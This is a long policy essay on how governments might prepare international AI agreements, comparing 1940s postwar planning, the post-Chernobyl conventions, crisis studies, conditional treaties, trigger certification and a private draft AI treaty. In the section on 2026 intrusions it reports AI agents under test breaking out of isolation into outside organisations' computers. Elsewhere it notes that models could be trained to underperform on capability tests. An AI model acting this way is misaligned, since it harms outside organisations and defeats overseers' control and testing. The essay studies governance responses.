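On 24 January 1943, after meeting Churchill in Casablanca, Roosevelt told reporters that the Allies would accept only unconditional surrender from Germany, Italy and Japan. He wanted to avoid a repeat of 1918, when the Allies granted Germany an armistice while its troops still stood on foreign soil, and German nationalists later claimed that the army had not lost in the field. The demand ruled out bargaining with an enemy government over the peace, so the planners had fewer outcomes to prepare for. They could plan for a complete victory, after which the Allies would decide among themselves what came next.

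The Allies did not apply the demand for unconditional surrender strictly. They negotiated an armistice with Italy in September 1943, and they let Japan keep its emperor in 1945. But Germany's government ceased to exist, and in June 1945 the four occupying powers declared that they had taken over its authority. It was therefore clear that the war in Europe was over, without a committee having to rule on it.

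Forecasts of when the war would end were poor. In early September 1944, during the Dumbarton Oaks talks, Allied intelligence officers predicted that organised German resistance would probably end by 1 December, which was five months too early. An end that always seemed a few months away probably gave the negotiators more reason to finish the text than a fixed date two years off would have.

Van der Merwe and Hadshar note that the great powers had settled all but a few details of the UN Charter before the San Francisco conference began on 25 April 1945. American and Soviet troops met at the river Elbe that day, and Germany surrendered thirteen days later. The alliance started to loosen at once. On 12 May officials in Washington cut off Lend-Lease shipments to the Soviet Union and called back ships at sea, before reversing part of the order. In San Francisco the Soviet delegation insisted that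 a permanent member could veto the mere discussion of a dispute, which would have undone the Yalta compromise. Truman sent Harry Hopkins, once Roosevelt's closest adviser, to Moscow. Stalin complained to him about the shipments but gave way on the veto on 6 June, and the delegates signed the Charter less than three weeks later. The war with Japan was not over, Washington wanted Soviet help in it, and Stalin still had some use for American goodwill.

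The timing of the other postwar texts fits this. The Allies finished the IMF's articles and the UN Charter during the war, and both came into force. Negotiators worked on the trade organisation, the Security Council's troops and the control of atomic energy mostly after victory, and all three plans failed. The comparison is imperfect, because drafters tend to leave the hardest subjects until last. Governments did found NATO after the war, but without the Soviet Union, so the loss of leverage seems to have mattered most between allies who were becoming rivals.

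The war also meant that drafters did not have to persuade governments to give up seats in a working institution. The League of Nations had long since stopped keeping the peace, and in April 1946 its last assembly dissolved it and handed its property to the United Nations.

### Why AI has no such date

Many people expect AI that matches or exceeds human experts, but their forecasts lie decades apart. They would not agree on the day it arrived either, because capability rises by degrees, companies test their strongest models in private, and researchers define the goal differently. Unlike the end of the Second World War, its arrival would involve no surrender, and existing companies, ministries and alliances would carry on. Leverage would shift, but only those behind the leader would lose it, so the leader would have little reason to hurry to reach an agreement.

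For this reason, some writers hope a crisis will bring about change. Chesterman calls it a "harsh truth" that major change in the institutions of world order requires a crisis, and cites the League, which followed the First World War, the United Nations, which followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which followed Hiroshima.

A crisis is harder to plan for than a victory because drafters cannot know what form it will take. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House list possibilities that include engineered diseases, autonomous weapons that pick the wrong target, and the failure of an AI provider on which banks and hospitals depend. A treaty on reporting laboratory accidents would be of little use after a banking collapse. Governments may also disagree about what caused the crisis, whereas no one disputed who had won in 1945. The opportunity to act is short,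 because attention moves on and opponents of change regroup.

| | Expected though undated | Visible to all | Destroys old arrangements | Leverage falls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victory in 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, among the allies |
| Arrival of very advanced AI | Yes, but forecasts lie decades apart | No | Not by itself | Only for the followers |
| A major AI accident | Possible, in an unknown form | Usually, though its cause may not be | Rarely | Yes, as attention fades |
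| An agreed trigger | Yes, if governments have signed it | Only if someone certifies it | No | Only if the text says so |

### Five months after Chernobyl

The best evidence that a crisis can replace a clear end point comes from nuclear safety. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced the accident on 28 April, after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, governments meeting in Vienna opened two conventions for signature, one requiring states to give early notice of a nuclear accident and the other covering help after one.

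Little of that time went into writing the texts. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the agency's board decided on 21 May to convene a drafting group. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and adopted both texts by consensus on 15 August. In September the board sent them to a special session of all the members. The notification convention needed only three states to enter into force, and did so on 27 October. Before then, most countries with working nuclear plants had promised to observe it voluntarily, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported.

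The experts could work this fast because they already had two sets of guidelines, which the board had told them to take into account, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). Work on these began in February 1982, when the board asked for a study of mutual help in emergencies, according to the first set, the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984). The second set, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985), came from experts of 19 states, including the Soviet Union and the United States, who met in May 1984. GAO's *Nuclear Power Safety* (1988) dates the second set to 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident. But the printed copy is dated January 1985, and Szasz (1986), who introduced the conventions for a law journal, also put the work before the accident.

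The notification convention follows the 1985 guidelines closely. Under the guidelines, a state should report an event if radioactive material might cross into another state and could matter for safety there. Article 1 of the convention applies nearly the same test. The guidelines also list seven kinds of information to send, including the plant's identity, the nature of the accident, the weather and monitoring results. Article 5 of the convention includes all seven and adds the cause of the accident and a prediction of how the release will behave.

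The drafters' main change was to make the rules binding. The guidelines had been advice for neighbouring states that wished to make arrangements with one another, whereas the convention created a duty to notify any state that an accident might affect, neighbouring or not. According to GAO, most members had come to think the guidelines should bind the states that signed up, partly because the Soviet Union had failed to give prompt warning.

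Draft agreements had achieved much less without an accident. According to the IAEA Bulletin, the IAEA sent its members model agreements on emergency help in 1967, but nearly twenty years later the only such agreement the agency itself had joined was a Nordic one from 1963. *The IAEA Emergency Response System*, an unsigned account and so a weak source, traces the guidelines of the 1980s to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. If that account is right, even the non-binding guidelines came from an accident, and it took a worse one, at Chernobyl, to make them binding.

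Several other things made agreement easy. The IAEA already had a board that could meet within weeks. The duty to warn neighbouring states was light, and the Soviet Union, the state at fault, also wanted a treaty. In a televised speech on 14 May, its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had proposed an international system of prompt warning. His government's silence had embarrassed him, and a general rule would apply to every state, not just his own.

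The conventions were also narrow. The duty to notify did not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though the five nuclear powers said they would report any that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. As GAO pointed out, neither convention covers the safe running of reactors or the prevention of accidents. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and even that one relies on members reviewing one another's reports. So after Chernobyl, governments quickly turned the rules that were already drafted into law, but took eight years to adopt a convention on reactor safety. Having a draft ready may not be the only reason for the difference, since rules on how a country runs its reactors are much more intrusive than a duty to report an accident.

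The notification convention has lasted, and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties. Drafters of AI rules can use the window after Chernobyl as a rough measure. If attention after an AI accident lasted five months, a group that needed 17 months for a rough text, as the American planners did, would have to do a year's work beforehand.

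### What Chatham House found in three crises

Wilkinson and colleagues build their case for preparation on three other crises, chosen because the responses to them differed so much.

In the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks failed in several major economies at about the same time. Central banks and finance ministries lent freely. The G20, until then a meeting of finance ministers, became the main forum for leaders. In 2009 an existing body for financial supervisors became the Financial Stability Board, with a larger membership and a stronger mandate. Governments then agreed on stricter rules for how much capital banks must hold.

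In May 2017 WannaCry, software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted hospitals across Britain. Informal contacts between companies and Britain's new cyber security centre worked well, and the British government centralised its planning afterwards. Internationally the attack changed little, because no institution had the authority or the procedures to respond. States cited it in later United Nations talks on acceptable behaviour in cyberspace, but the norms under discussion dated from 2015.

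COVID-19 did far more harm than either, with estimates of excess deaths running from 19 million to 36 million. Governments still set their lockdown policies separately and competed for vaccines. The recent pandemic agreement leaves equal access to medicines and long-term funding largely to each state's goodwill.

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis mostly strengthens existing institutions and rarely creates new ones. They expect the best results when the problem is clear, the harm affects all the major powers alike, specialists have established authority, and a mechanism for coordination already exists.

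The World Health Organization had existed since 1948, and binding health regulations required states to report outbreaks. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute its failure to its lack of enforcement powers, but the IAEA could not force anyone to do anything in 1986 either. If an institution counts as strong only when the response goes well, no case could count against the finding on institutions. Both cases better fit a narrower finding, that an institution can quickly get governments to adopt a duty that requires little of them but cannot get them to share scarce goods, such as vaccines in 2021.

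Wilkinson and colleagues mainly advise preparing "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks, which are complete drafts that governments can take up when a crisis comes. Each draft would have a fixed core and separate modules for different kinds of crisis, and would rely on enforcement bodies that already work. They say that states must agree on the key obligations at the first-draft stage, which is a demanding condition because their paper also argues that the main powers cannot currently agree. The 1985 guidelines avoided this problem because specialists wrote them as advice, so no government had to commit itself.

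Their example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs, a group of powerful greenhouse gases, to the ozone treaty. American officials had a complete draft years earlier. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work together on reducing HFCs, and the other governments came to support the amendment over the next three years. No disaster prompted its adoption. So a prepared draft may be adopted after a deal between two leaders as well as after a catastrophe.

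### Crises that change little, or change things badly

The claim that major institutions require a crisis is based on institutions that exist, and it leaves out the crises that produced little. In June 1933, in the depths of the Depression, delegates from 66 countries met in London to stabilise currencies and revive trade. Roosevelt rejected the currency plan in July, and the conference broke up with nothing settled. Hiroshima led to the Baruch Plan, which failed. The IAEA did not open until twelve years after the bomb, with the much smaller task of promoting civilian nuclear power and checking that nobody diverted it to weapons. Repeated climate disasters have not led to emission cuts of the necessary size.

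Rules made in a hurry can also be bad. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council ordered every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism and to freeze terrorists' money. It did not define terrorism, and some governments used the order against their domestic opponents. A Council committee also listed individuals whose assets all states had to freeze, without giving them a hearing. In 2008 the European Union's highest court struck down the measures against a listed Saudi businessman because they violated his basic rights.

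States that are absent when rules are made still have to live with them. Wilkinson and colleagues note that poorer countries suffered in the financial crisis but had little say over the remedies. A draft prepared in advance could help such countries, because it gives more governments time to read it and object. But it could equally help whoever wrote it, since a government or company with a finished text would have a great advantage in a crisis when nobody else had one.

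Planning around a crisis may also make people less eager to avoid one. Wilkinson and colleagues call their approach second-best, because ideally governments and companies would agree on a common solution before any crisis. A crisis bad enough to make the great powers act might also do damage that no agreement could repair. That risk is larger with a dangerous AI model than with a failing bank, because governments could not recall every copy of the model.

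### The intrusions of 2026

Events in 2026 were something like a small trial of the crisis argument. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents and believed it had isolated them. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations since April, during tests that staff had set up wrongly.

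The companies acted first. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped some external tests and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its training. After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused work with its most capable models more broadly and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI set this condition itself and would also decide when it was met.

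On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and not legally binding, although Trump called it morally binding. It came ten weeks after OpenAI traced the July attack to its own agents. After Chernobyl, governments negotiated two treaties in less than 20 weeks.

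The intrusions may not have caused the accord. Dario Amodei's essay on slowing development appeared between the two, and several executives had already called for regulation. The most direct result between governments was the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September, which still lacked a definition of an incident.

The shock may have been too small. The known damage fell on a handful of organisations, nearly everything happened inside American companies, and no foreign public was exposed to anything like nuclear fallout. Or a shock of any size may not be enough. COVID-19 killed millions and led to little international agreement, while Chernobyl killed far fewer people but its fallout led to two international conventions within five months.

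The intrusions don't show which of these readings is right, because they were small and no agreed text was ready when they happened. They had about two of the four characteristics that Chatham House lists. The companies admitted what had happened, so the cause was fairly clear, and computer security has respected specialists. But the harm did not fall on all the major powers, and no international body was responsible for responding. Given that combination, we would expect a response at home and little abroad, which is roughly what happened. A bigger accident would probably push governments further, but they would still have to work out what their treaty should say.

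The nearest equivalent to the 1985 nuclear guidelines would be an agreed description of an AI incident worth reporting. Judging by the nuclear texts, it would need a test for which incidents count, such as any case in which an AI system entered, or might have entered, computers outside its operator's control in another country. It would also need a list of facts to send, including the time, the kind of system, the computers it reached and the steps taken to contain it. Each state would need a contact point that answers day and night. Companies would resist handing over details that reveal what their models can do, so the list would have to let a state warn others without describing the model. Specialists could write all this as advice now, before any government promised to follow it.

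### Thresholds and conditional treaties

An agreed trigger is an event or measurement that governments choose in advance to bring a prepared text or duty into force. AI development has no clear end date, and the trigger serves as a substitute.

Banking already has triggers of this kind. Regulators score the largest banks every year on their size, their links to other banks and similar measures. A bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital, so nobody has to argue each time about whether a bank is dangerous. But the rule works because supervisors can demand the figures from banks, and few governments can yet demand such figures from AI companies.

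For AI, the measure could be a capability. Finke mentions systems that can copy themselves without help, do a large share of today's mental work, or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. Such a threshold tracks the danger more closely than a limit on computing power does, and it would not go out of date as training became more efficient. But it is much harder to define, and nobody has a definition that would survive a determined effort to get round it. A company could train a model to do badly on the official test, or avoid testing it for the capability at all.

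A conditional treaty applies the same idea between states. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, proposed one in 2024. The United States, China and others would sign now, and would halt unsafe training only if public AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping control. A government that doubts the danger could sign without expecting to have to halt anything, and neither side would have to stop first.

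But signatures that are easy to obtain are weak commitments. A leading government may sign because it expects the trigger never to come. If the trigger does come, that government may be weeks away from a decisive gain and only then see how much it agreed to give up. Conditions can also be set so that they are never met. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the General Assembly adopted in September 1996, comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them, including the United States and China, have not, so the treaty is still not in force thirty years later. The notification convention of 1986 needed only three states. A low threshold suits a duty that is useful even among a few members. A ban on testing or a cap on training does little good if a main rival stays out, so its drafters are bound to set a high threshold.

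### Agreements with a planned exit

Governments might accept a limit more readily if they knew how it would end. Finke looked at eight arms and environmental agreements and found that none specified the conditions that would fulfill its purpose. Members can leave any of them after giving notice, and some also run for a fixed term.

Finke judges possible exit conditions by whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell that they have been met, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. These standards conflict. A fixed date is easy to check and has often been used before, but it has no connection with whether AI has become safer. Proof that researchers can make advanced AI safe would track the danger well, but specialists don't yet agree on what would count as proof. Finke considers a period without AI incidents weak evidence, because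 safe behaviour by limited systems is a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also stage an incident.

He therefore proposes an agreement in two stages. The limits would apply at once and run for five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for easing them, covering loss of control, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The parties would have to agree on these conditions. If they could not, they might extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

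Like the ozone treaties, Finke's plan leaves a difficult decision for later, but it postpones only how the limits would end, not the limits themselves. That suits a fast-moving technology. The plan's weakness is that the limits would lapse if the parties agreed on nothing, so a state that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and wait. A leader whose advantage was growing would have reason to do this. If the limits instead continued until all parties agreed to ease them, the state that was behind could block any easing indefinitely, and the leader would probably not sign.

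Of two earlier treaties with a fixed date, one collapsed and the other was extended. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battleships of the main naval powers until at least the end of 1936, when any member that had given two years' notice could leave. Japan gave notice in December 1934 so that it could leave at the end of 1936, and a new naval race followed. Finke says the treaty lasted 24 years, but it lasted less than 15. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons used the occasion to get a promise that negotiators would finish a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. The negotiators finished it on time, but it has never taken effect. In both cases, the date gave more leverage to states that could credibly threaten to leave or refuse an extension.

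### The end of 2026 as a deadline

Campaigners have tried to set a deadline themselves. In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, a group of scientists, former officials and other public figures called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines" for AI, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that no state would allow. More than 300 experts have backed the call, Wilkinson and colleagues report, and the proposed subjects include child safety and nuclear, chemical and biological risks.

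Governments had not reached such an agreement by late November 2026, when Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules. The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on human control of military AI covers one likely red line, but the call was also for enforcement.

The deadline has some value because anyone can tell if governments miss it. But it lacks what made victory an effective end point, since nothing ends on 31 December 2026 and no government loses anything by missing the date. By contrast, Britain hurried to meet the IMF's deadline of 31 December 1945 because missing it would have put the American loan at risk. Governments seem to act on a deadline when they would lose something they want by missing it.

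### Who would certify a trigger

Everyone saw Germany surrender, but someone would have to announce that an AI system had crossed a threshold. Whoever made that announcement would have great power, since it could halt a company's work or a country's programme.

Companies know the most about their own models, but they also have the strongest reasons to announce late that a trigger has been reached. Even OpenAI and Microsoft, which are partners, stopped relying on one company's judgment. Under their original contract, OpenAI's board would decide whether the company had reached artificial general intelligence, which would have reduced Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim.

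Public AI safety institutes could test the models, and Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes formal powers in a crisis. If a treaty relied on an American and a Chinese institute, it would have to state whether both must judge a model dangerous or one is enough. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose, for example, that developers finish 20 strong models a year, one of them dangerous, and that each institute catches 90 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless ones.

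| Who can set off the trigger | Chance of catching the dangerous model | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| One institute alone | 90% | about 1 |
| Only both together | 81% | 1 in about 20 years |
| Either of the two | 99% | nearly 2 |

About half of a single institute's alarms would be false, even though its tests are quite accurate, because dangerous models are rare. Requiring both institutes to raise the alarm would nearly remove false alarms, but it would miss the dangerous model in about one year in five and let each government protect its own companies. If one institute's alarm were enough, either government could halt its rival's work at will. The two-institute figures hold only if the institutes make their mistakes independently. If they used the same tests, a second opinion would add much less.

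An international panel avoids the problem of rival institutes but has other problems. In January 2020 the World Health Organization's emergency committee was divided over the new coronavirus, and the director-general declared an international emergency only on 30 January, a week after the committee first met. The delay probably mattered less than the weakness of the declaration, which obliged governments to do very little, and many waited until March to act. A panel's certification that a trigger had been met would likewise be only a warning unless it obliged governments to act.

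The Security Council could attach duties to a trigger, but any permanent member could veto the finding that it had been met. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a way round this. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could not stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on paper in September, though Russia and China refused to accept this as lawful. An AI treaty would need a procedure that worked against a great power, not just a middle-sized state like Iran. For that purpose, the useful part of the Iranian model may be the 30 days, which gave everyone a fixed period to negotiate before the consequences began.

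## Who holds the pen: official mandate, expert agreement and consent at home

Thirty days of negotiation help only if the negotiators can speak for their governments and get the result approved at home. The usual five conditions leave this out. They describe the circumstances in which the planners of the 1940s worked, but not who the planners were, whether they agreed with one another, or who had to accept what they wrote. Three further conditions cover these points:

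- An official mandate is a government's instruction to particular people to write a text on its behalf.
- Expert agreement exists when specialists in several countries see a problem and its possible remedies in similar enough ways to settle on one design.
- Consent at home is the agreement of those who could stop a government from ratifying a text or carrying it out, such as a legislature, an opposition party or the public.

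### Two plans that Congress never approved

The League of Nations had several of the usual advantages. The victors had fought a shared enemy, the war had a clear end, and the United States was the world's largest economy and its allies' creditor. President Wilson also had expert help from the Inquiry, a secret group of about 150 geographers, historians, political scientists and others that he set up in 1917 to prepare for the peace. The journalist Walter Lippmann was its research director. Van der Merwe and Hadshar credit the group with a significant part of the League's design. The group worked mostly on borders, though, and the Covenant grew out of drafts by Wilson, his adviser Edward House and British officials. The clearest link between the Inquiry and the Covenant is David Hunter Miller, the group's legal expert, who wrote with a British colleague the text that the Paris commission worked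 from.

Wilson lacked the support of the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. In October 1918 he asked voters to elect a Democratic Congress, but Republicans won both houses. The only Republican among the five American peace commissioners was Henry White, a retired diplomat with little influence in his party. In March 1919 Senator Henry Cabot Lodge read out a statement in which 37 Republican senators and senators-elect, more than enough to block a treaty, rejected the Covenant as it stood.

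Wilson won some changes in Paris, including a right to withdraw. But he refused the reservations Lodge wanted to attach, especially one that let Congress decide each time whether to defend another member. On 19 March 1920 senators voted 49 to 35 for the treaty with reservations, seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Most of the 35 were Democrats following Wilson's instructions. A majority of senators therefore supported some version of the League, and a president who had consulted senators earlier might have found one that could get two-thirds.

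The main objection to joining the League was the promise to defend other members. Van der Merwe and Hadshar report instead that Congress rejected the League because it gave the United States no veto. But every member of the League's Council had a veto, as Ehrhardt notes in Engelsberg Ideas.

The International Trade Organization was never established, despite American dominance and years of preparation. It would have overseen tariffs, import quotas, cartels, commodity agreements and parts of employment and investment policy. British and American officials had been discussing postwar trade since 1942. The State Department published proposals in December 1945, and governments worked through successive drafts in London, New York and Geneva before 53 of them signed the charter in Havana in March 1948. Truman sent it to Congress in April 1949. A House committee held hearings a year later, but neither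 house voted, although Truman's party controlled both. In December 1950 the administration announced that it would not ask Congress again to approve the charter.

William Diebold, an American economist, explained the failure in *The End of the I.T.O.* (1952). Protectionists disliked the charter because it would lower tariffs. Business groups he called perfectionists wanted freer trade and disliked the charter because it allowed too many exceptions, such as those for countries short of foreign currency. Those exceptions had persuaded other governments to sign, but they turned the charter's natural supporters in the United States against it. By 1948 the organisation also lacked a shared enemy and an end point, so opposition at home may not be the whole explanation.

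One part of the plan survived because Congress had consented to it beforehand. A 1934 trade law, which Congress renewed in 1945, let the president cut tariffs by agreement with other countries. Truman used this power to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which 23 countries concluded in October 1947 as a stopgap until the new organisation opened. The agreement lasted until 1995.

### Officials with a president behind them

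An official mandate gave the American planners access to people and information, and it gave other governments a reason to take their drafts seriously. By late July 1944 the four great powers had exchanged their plans for a world organisation. Governments would hardly have exchanged such plans with a private group.

Planners needed a mandate from high enough in their government. Maksim Litvinov, the Soviet diplomat who knew the League best, proposed an alliance of the great powers backed by separate agreements between them, including some on spheres of influence. His government did not adopt the idea, according to Engelsberg Ideas. In London, Gladwyn Jebb of the Foreign Office and the historian Charles Webster led the planning, while Churchill mostly ignored it and sometimes derailed it with his own schemes. The British planners still produced a full set of proposals, so a ministry's backing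 was enough for drafting. But Roosevelt's approval counted most. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, following Ehrhardt, write that the British let the Americans take credit for shared work to help the plan in American politics.

Even a good mandate doesn't guarantee a usable text, as the State Department's committee of 1940 showed.

### Economists who agreed

In December 1941, a week after Pearl Harbor, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked his adviser Harry Dexter White to design an international currency fund. White and his British counterpart, Keynes, started with more similar ideas than their governments did. According to Ikenberry (1992), in *A World Economy Restored*, the State Department wanted trade without discrimination, while the British cabinet wanted full employment and was considering keeping its trade preferences for the empire. Trade talks deadlocked, and officials from the two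 treasuries moved the discussion to money, where Keynes's ideas offered a "middle ground" between free markets and state control.

The economists agreed that currencies should be stable and convertible, and that changes in exchange rates should be subject to international agreement. They also wanted a common reserve to lend to countries in deficit, so that those countries would not have to shrink their economies to balance their payments. Ikenberry (1993), in *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods*, attributes much of this agreement to shared experience. The gold standard had forced painful adjustments, and the currency swings and trade discrimination of the 1930s had discredited the main alternative. Economists had shared no such view in 1919. Alvin Hansen, an American economist who worked on the postwar plans, recalled that the aim then had been to return to laissez-faire as quickly as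 possible.

In Ikenberry's account, governments recruited these experts, who became a group only by negotiating with one another. Politicians listened mainly because the experts' ideas made new coalitions possible, not because they deferred to neutral scientists. He says his argument would be undermined by evidence that leaders already held these views and hired people who shared them, or that they would have reached the same settlement anyway. The second possibility is hard to exclude, because Britain needed American money. Richard Gardner, the leading historian of the negotiations, saw them more as a clash of national interests. The size of the fund supports him, since it ended up much closer to White's figure than to Keynes's.

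The trade talks support Ikenberry. The same two governments, with the same gap in power, had no middle ground on trade, and they covered their differences with exceptions, some of which American business later rejected. If power had been enough to produce a workable agreement, it should have produced one on trade too. But moving to an easier subject did not make trade any easier, so AI talks that begin with warnings may not progress to limits.

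### Winning over the opposition before the vote

Roosevelt campaigned for the League as the Democratic candidate for vice-president in 1920 and lost. Two decades later, he and his officials brought Republicans in long before there was a treaty to vote on.

On 21 September 1943 the House passed Representative J. William Fulbright's resolution in favour of "appropriate international machinery" to keep the peace. On 5 November the Senate passed a similar one from Senator Tom Connally by 85 votes to 5. Most members of Congress had therefore endorsed the aim before the State Department wrote its December draft. From April 1944 Hull discussed the plans with eight senators from both parties, and in August he agreed with John Foster Dulles, who was advising the Republican presidential candidate, to keep the subject out of the election campaign. The delegation to San Francisco included Arthur Vandenberg,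 a Republican senator who had once opposed American involvement abroad. The Treasury also involved both parties in the monetary plans, taking a Republican from each house to Bretton Woods. In the summer of 1945 the agreements passed the House by 345 votes to 18 and the Senate by 61 to 16.

Public opinion was already moving in Roosevelt's direction because Pearl Harbor had discredited isolationism. He also changed the design to win consent. Engelsberg Ideas reports that he and Hull doubted that Americans would join an organisation built on a Council of Europe or a Council of Asia, which helps explain why Welles's proposal for regional councils failed. At Tehran, Roosevelt told Stalin that the American public would not accept separate organisations for Europe and the Far East, and Stalin came to accept a single body. The administration also dropped an international police force, partly because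 Congress would have had to authorise the use of American troops. The plan passed the Senate easily in part because Roosevelt's officials had already removed what senators were likely to reject.

### What private groups contributed

The Council on Foreign Relations ran its War and Peace Studies from 1939 to 1945 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and sent the State Department more than 600 memoranda. Particular articles of the Charter are hard to trace to these memoranda, but the people involved are easier to trace. When the department formed its advisory committee in 1942, people who had drafted memoranda as private citizens began drafting them as government advisers. They included Hamilton Fish Armstrong, who edited the council's journal, and Isaiah Bowman, a geographer who had worked on the Inquiry.

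The Commission to Study the Organization of Peace began in 1939 under James Shotwell, a historian who had belonged to the Inquiry. Van der Merwe and Hadshar write that one of its reports formed the basis of the American proposals for Dumbarton Oaks. That is probably too strong, since the outline that Welles's subcommittee wrote in 1942 already had much of the proposals' structure. The commission contributed more by building support for the plan. In October 1944 it brought together fifty organisations, from labour unions to the American Legion, which agreed to campaign for the plan alongside the State Department.

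The State Department chose which groups to invite to the San Francisco conference, and left out isolationists and supporters of world government. The groups that attended got the word "education", a commission on human rights, and an article on consulting non-governmental organisations into the Charter. The delegates ignored them on security, the veto and trusteeship. Private groups in the 1940s could therefore supply ideas and people, and rally supporters, but they had little effect where the great powers had interests at stake.

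### A complete AI treaty without a government

The most complete draft of a treaty on advanced AI comes from a private group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues published it in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary that explains the reasons for it and describes precedents in earlier treaties or laws.

| Subject | What the draft would require |
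|---|---|
| Decisions | A council of the United States and China acts by consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of a technical body |
| Training | No runs above 10²⁴ operations, or above 10²³ when the run further trains an existing model. Above 10²², an American and a Chinese inspector on site must both approve |
| Chips | Governments register every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips within 120 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips |
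| Research | No work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and none on faster AI chips |
| Detection | Asylum for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, and up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country |
| Enforcement | Sanctions first, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort, including against countries outside the treaty |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, during which the state gives up or disables its large chip clusters |

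Verification would combine several methods because none is reliable enough alone. Data centres would have inspectors on site, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to check the results. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so limiting those connections would make large training runs impractical while letting a data centre keep serving customers. Research is harder to monitor, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could follow the activities of a group that size.

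The draft's weak points favour its two strongest members, the United States and China. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole council, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The council would also review each use of force by consensus, so either could prevent a finding against itself. Foreign inspectors could have less physical access to data centres that a state considers sensitive, although a military site is an obvious place to hide a secret programme. As a partial remedy, Scher and colleagues would have both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything that the technical body learned. Other members would have even less protection, because the council could amend the treaty without their votes, whereas amending the United Nations Charter requires the approval of two-thirds of the members, including the five permanent members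 of the Security Council.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call their numbers guesses, leave many definitions to unwritten annexes, and expect governments to split the contents among several agreements. They point out that a precedent shows a measure is politically possible, not that it would work for AI. Their scheme also assumes that governments stop before AI becomes dangerous merely to run, because monitoring the use of finished models would be more intrusive and might be impossible.

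The State Department's planners differed from Scher and colleagues more in official standing than in skill. Hull could take the draft of December 1943 to the president, who could choose between its alternatives, and American diplomats could then show it to allies. Scher and colleagues have no minister to make such a choice and no foreign counterparts whose reactions they can test. They are closer to Shotwell's commission, which also started outside government, but Shotwell wanted roughly what the administration wanted. Neither Washington nor Beijing has endorsed anything close to a halt to frontier AI, so as a political aim such a halt resembles world government, whose supporters the State Department kept away from San Francisco.

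Officials could still take over parts of it. The suggested first steps include finding out where AI chips are, sharing the locations of large data centres and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing. The two governments have since announced such a channel. Scher and colleagues also sketch a possible first stage in which the two presidents promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and elections.

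### Who else is drafting

Most other proposals describe an institution without writing its rules. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, cites a 2023 count of 47 such proposals, ranging from scientific panels to bodies that would enforce limits or share out benefits. Natorski also finds that states still control the agenda, the agreements and how they are carried out, even in meetings that include companies and campaigners. If so, even a good proposal needs a government to adopt it.

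Officials have written AI treaties when the duties were light. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or limit the training of AI models. The agreement that founded China's new AI organisation also had full government backing from the start.

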